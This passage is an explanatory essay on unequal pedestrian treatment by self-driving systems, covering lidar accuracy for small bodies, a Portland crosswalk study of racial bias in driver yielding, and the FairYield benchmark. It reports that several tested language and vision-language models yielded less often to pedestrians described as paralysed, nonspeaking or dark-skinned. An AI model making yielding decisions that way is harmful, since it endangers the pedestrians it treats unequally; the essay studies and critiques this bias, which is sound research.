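Being small is a disadvantage with lidar too. *Geometric Refinement and Distributional Alignment for Sim2Real Roadside LiDAR Detection* (2026) describes a roadside lidar system that found 86% of pedestrians by a loose standard but often got their positions slightly wrong. The system divides the ground into a grid, on which a pedestrian spans 2.4 cells and a car 6.4. The same position error therefore reduces accuracy, measured as the overlap between the estimated and true outlines, about 2.6 times as much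 for a pedestrian as for a car. The study did not compare children with adults, but the same geometry should also put narrower bodies at a disadvantage.

*Methodology for an Analysis of Influencing Factors on 3D Object Detection Performance* (2024) found that lidar detectors noticed more pedestrians than camera detectors, but did worse on people who were standing, sitting or lying down than on people who were moving. That is a disadvantage for someone waiting at the kerb, and perhaps for a wheelchair user. The Law Commission had also warned that developers may not have trained their systems on the full range of wheelchairs and mobility scooters, and Avery's point about skin colour does not address that concern.

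Nor does better detection guarantee equal treatment afterwards. Human drivers can usually see a pedestrian perfectly well and still choose not to stop.

### The Portland crosswalk experiment

*Racial Bias in Driver Yielding Behavior at Crosswalks* (Goddard, Kahn and Adkins, 2014) tested whether a pedestrian's race affects drivers' decisions to yield. Three Black men and three White men took turns crossing a one-way street in downtown Portland, Oregon, at the same marked crosswalk, which had no traffic signal. All were in their twenties, were of similar height and build, and wore the same grey shirt and khaki trousers. Each man stepped up to the kerb, turned slightly towards the traffic, tried to make eye contact and waited until a driver yielded. Observers out of the drivers' sight counted the cars and timed the wait.

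Each man made 15 crossings. The researchers analysed 88 of the 90 crossings, which involved 168 drivers (173 in the version Goddard and colleagues published in 2015).

| | Black pedestrians | White pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| Average wait | 9.79 s | 7.40 s |
| Average number of cars that passed first | 2.02 | 0.98 |
| First car stopped | 48.8% | 55.6% |
| Two or more cars passed | 45.2% | 22.2% |

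The Black men waited 32% longer on average. The difference in whether the first car stopped was small enough to be due to chance, so most of the disparity arose after one driver had gone past. Goddard and colleagues suggest that later drivers may have copied the first.

The experiment kept clothing, place and traffic much the same, which makes race a plausible cause. But it used one crosswalk and only three men in each group, so one man's manner at the kerb could have affected the averages. It also tested drivers' courtesy more than their obedience to the law, because Oregon doesn't require drivers to stop until a pedestrian has stepped into the crosswalk.

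A car trained on recordings of drivers who stop less often for Black pedestrians could learn to do the same, even if nobody labelled the pedestrians by race. If the policy plans directly from camera images, copying this pattern reduces the imitation loss. A policy whose planner receives only a position, a speed and the label "pedestrian" has much less opportunity to copy the bias. It could still pick up part of it from location if the recorded drivers yield less in mostly Black neighbourhoods.

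### FairYield

Some developers are experimenting with language models and vision-language models as a source of common sense for driving. These models learn from human text and images, so they may have absorbed human prejudices. *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding*, from September 2026, introduces FairYield, a benchmark that tests whether such models yield equally to different pedestrians, with one test for text and another for images.

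For the text test, the researchers chose driving images in which a pedestrian near the car was about to cross, and had a model write a description of each scene. They deleted any mention of the pedestrian's sex and discarded descriptions that implied the car had to stop, which left 3,157 scenarios. They made many copies of each, identical except for added information about the pedestrian's sex, ethnicity, religion, disability, age, skin tone or wealth, and asked four models whether the car should stop. Three were small models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and the fourth was OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o.

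| Model | Typical yielding rate | Examples of differences |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 | About 70% | 10% for "paralysed" pedestrians; 61% for women and 92% when the text gave no sex |
| Llama-3.1 | Nearly 100% | 95% for "paralysed" pedestrians and at least 99.6% for every other description of disability |
| Mistral | Nearly 100% | Lower for several groups defined by disability or age; 98% for women and 97% for men |
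| GPT-4o | Nearly 100% | About half a percentage point between some religions |

All four models yielded less often to pedestrians described as paralysed. This may be partly because the description was confusing, since a paralysed person walking into the road is close to a contradiction. But Qwen-3 also had some of its lowest yielding rates for pedestrians described as nonspeaking or as having ADHD, neither of which affects whether someone can cross. The models probably did not learn this from human drivers. In a 1992 experiment cited by Goddard and colleagues, drivers yielded more often to pedestrians carrying a cane.

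GPT-4o's differences are tiny, though a few are statistically significant. Half a percentage point is about 16 scenarios out of 3,157, and so many comparisons will produce some small differences by chance. It would still be wrong for a car to stop 99.5% of the time for people of one religion and 100% of the time for people of another, but this gap is much less concerning than Qwen-3's.

The image test began with 23,812 photographs, each with a single labelled pedestrian. No two photographs differ only in the pedestrian's race, so the researchers compared each model's answers with one another. They first asked whether the pedestrian meant to cross and whether the car had to stop for them to cross safely. When the model answered yes to both, they asked separately whether the car should stop and what the pedestrian's sex, ethnicity and other characteristics appeared to be. A fair and consistent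 model would stop equally often for every group.

The four models tested this way had between 7 and 13 billion parameters and were biased in different directions. Qwen-2.5-VL yielded to 7% of the people it classed as fair-skinned and none of those it classed as dark-skinned. SPHINX yielded to 20% of those it classed as Black and 10% of those it classed as White. Qwen-3-VL yielded to 35% of women and 28% of men. The researchers had to leave out GPT-4o because a safeguard against profiling stopped it from guessing people's characteristics, which made it harder to check for bias.

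These percentages come from models that could not drive. Their typical yielding rates ranged from 1% to 30% in scenes that the same model had just identified as requiring the car to stop. The model also guessed which group each person belonged to, and people it classed as dark-skinned may have appeared more often at night or farther away. The text test is better evidence because only the description changed.

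Neither test used a deployed driving system. The models were all general-purpose and mostly small, had no training in driving, and gave one-word answers about a still scene. Hua and colleagues included models adapted for driving when they asked questions about pedestrians, but the questions were about what the pedestrian was doing, not whether to yield. Most models were about equally accurate for men and women. FairYield is therefore a reason to test any language model that a company puts in control of a car, and provides a method for doing so, but it is not evidence that robotaxis now on the road yield unequally.

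### Whether the car should know who is crossing

The FairYield researchers suggest removing personal details before a model decides whether to yield, because on average the models yielded more often without them. That seems right for race, religion and wealth, which have no bearing on whether a car should stop. It would also be fairly easy in a system that describes the scene in words before deciding. The model that wrote FairYield's descriptions mentioned the pedestrian's sex 258 times without being prompted to, so a developer would need to check that the filter worked.

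Age and disability are harder to handle, because ignoring them can leave people less safe. Someone walking at 1.4 m/s crosses a 7 m road in 5 seconds, while someone moving at 0.8 m/s needs nearly 9. A car can measure that speed once the person is moving, but before they leave the kerb, a cane or a wheelchair may be the only sign that they will need longer. A developer could allow the policy to use such information to wait longer or leave more room, but never to yield less. FairYield's text test could check whether a model follows that rule by comparing its responses to the same scene with and without each description.
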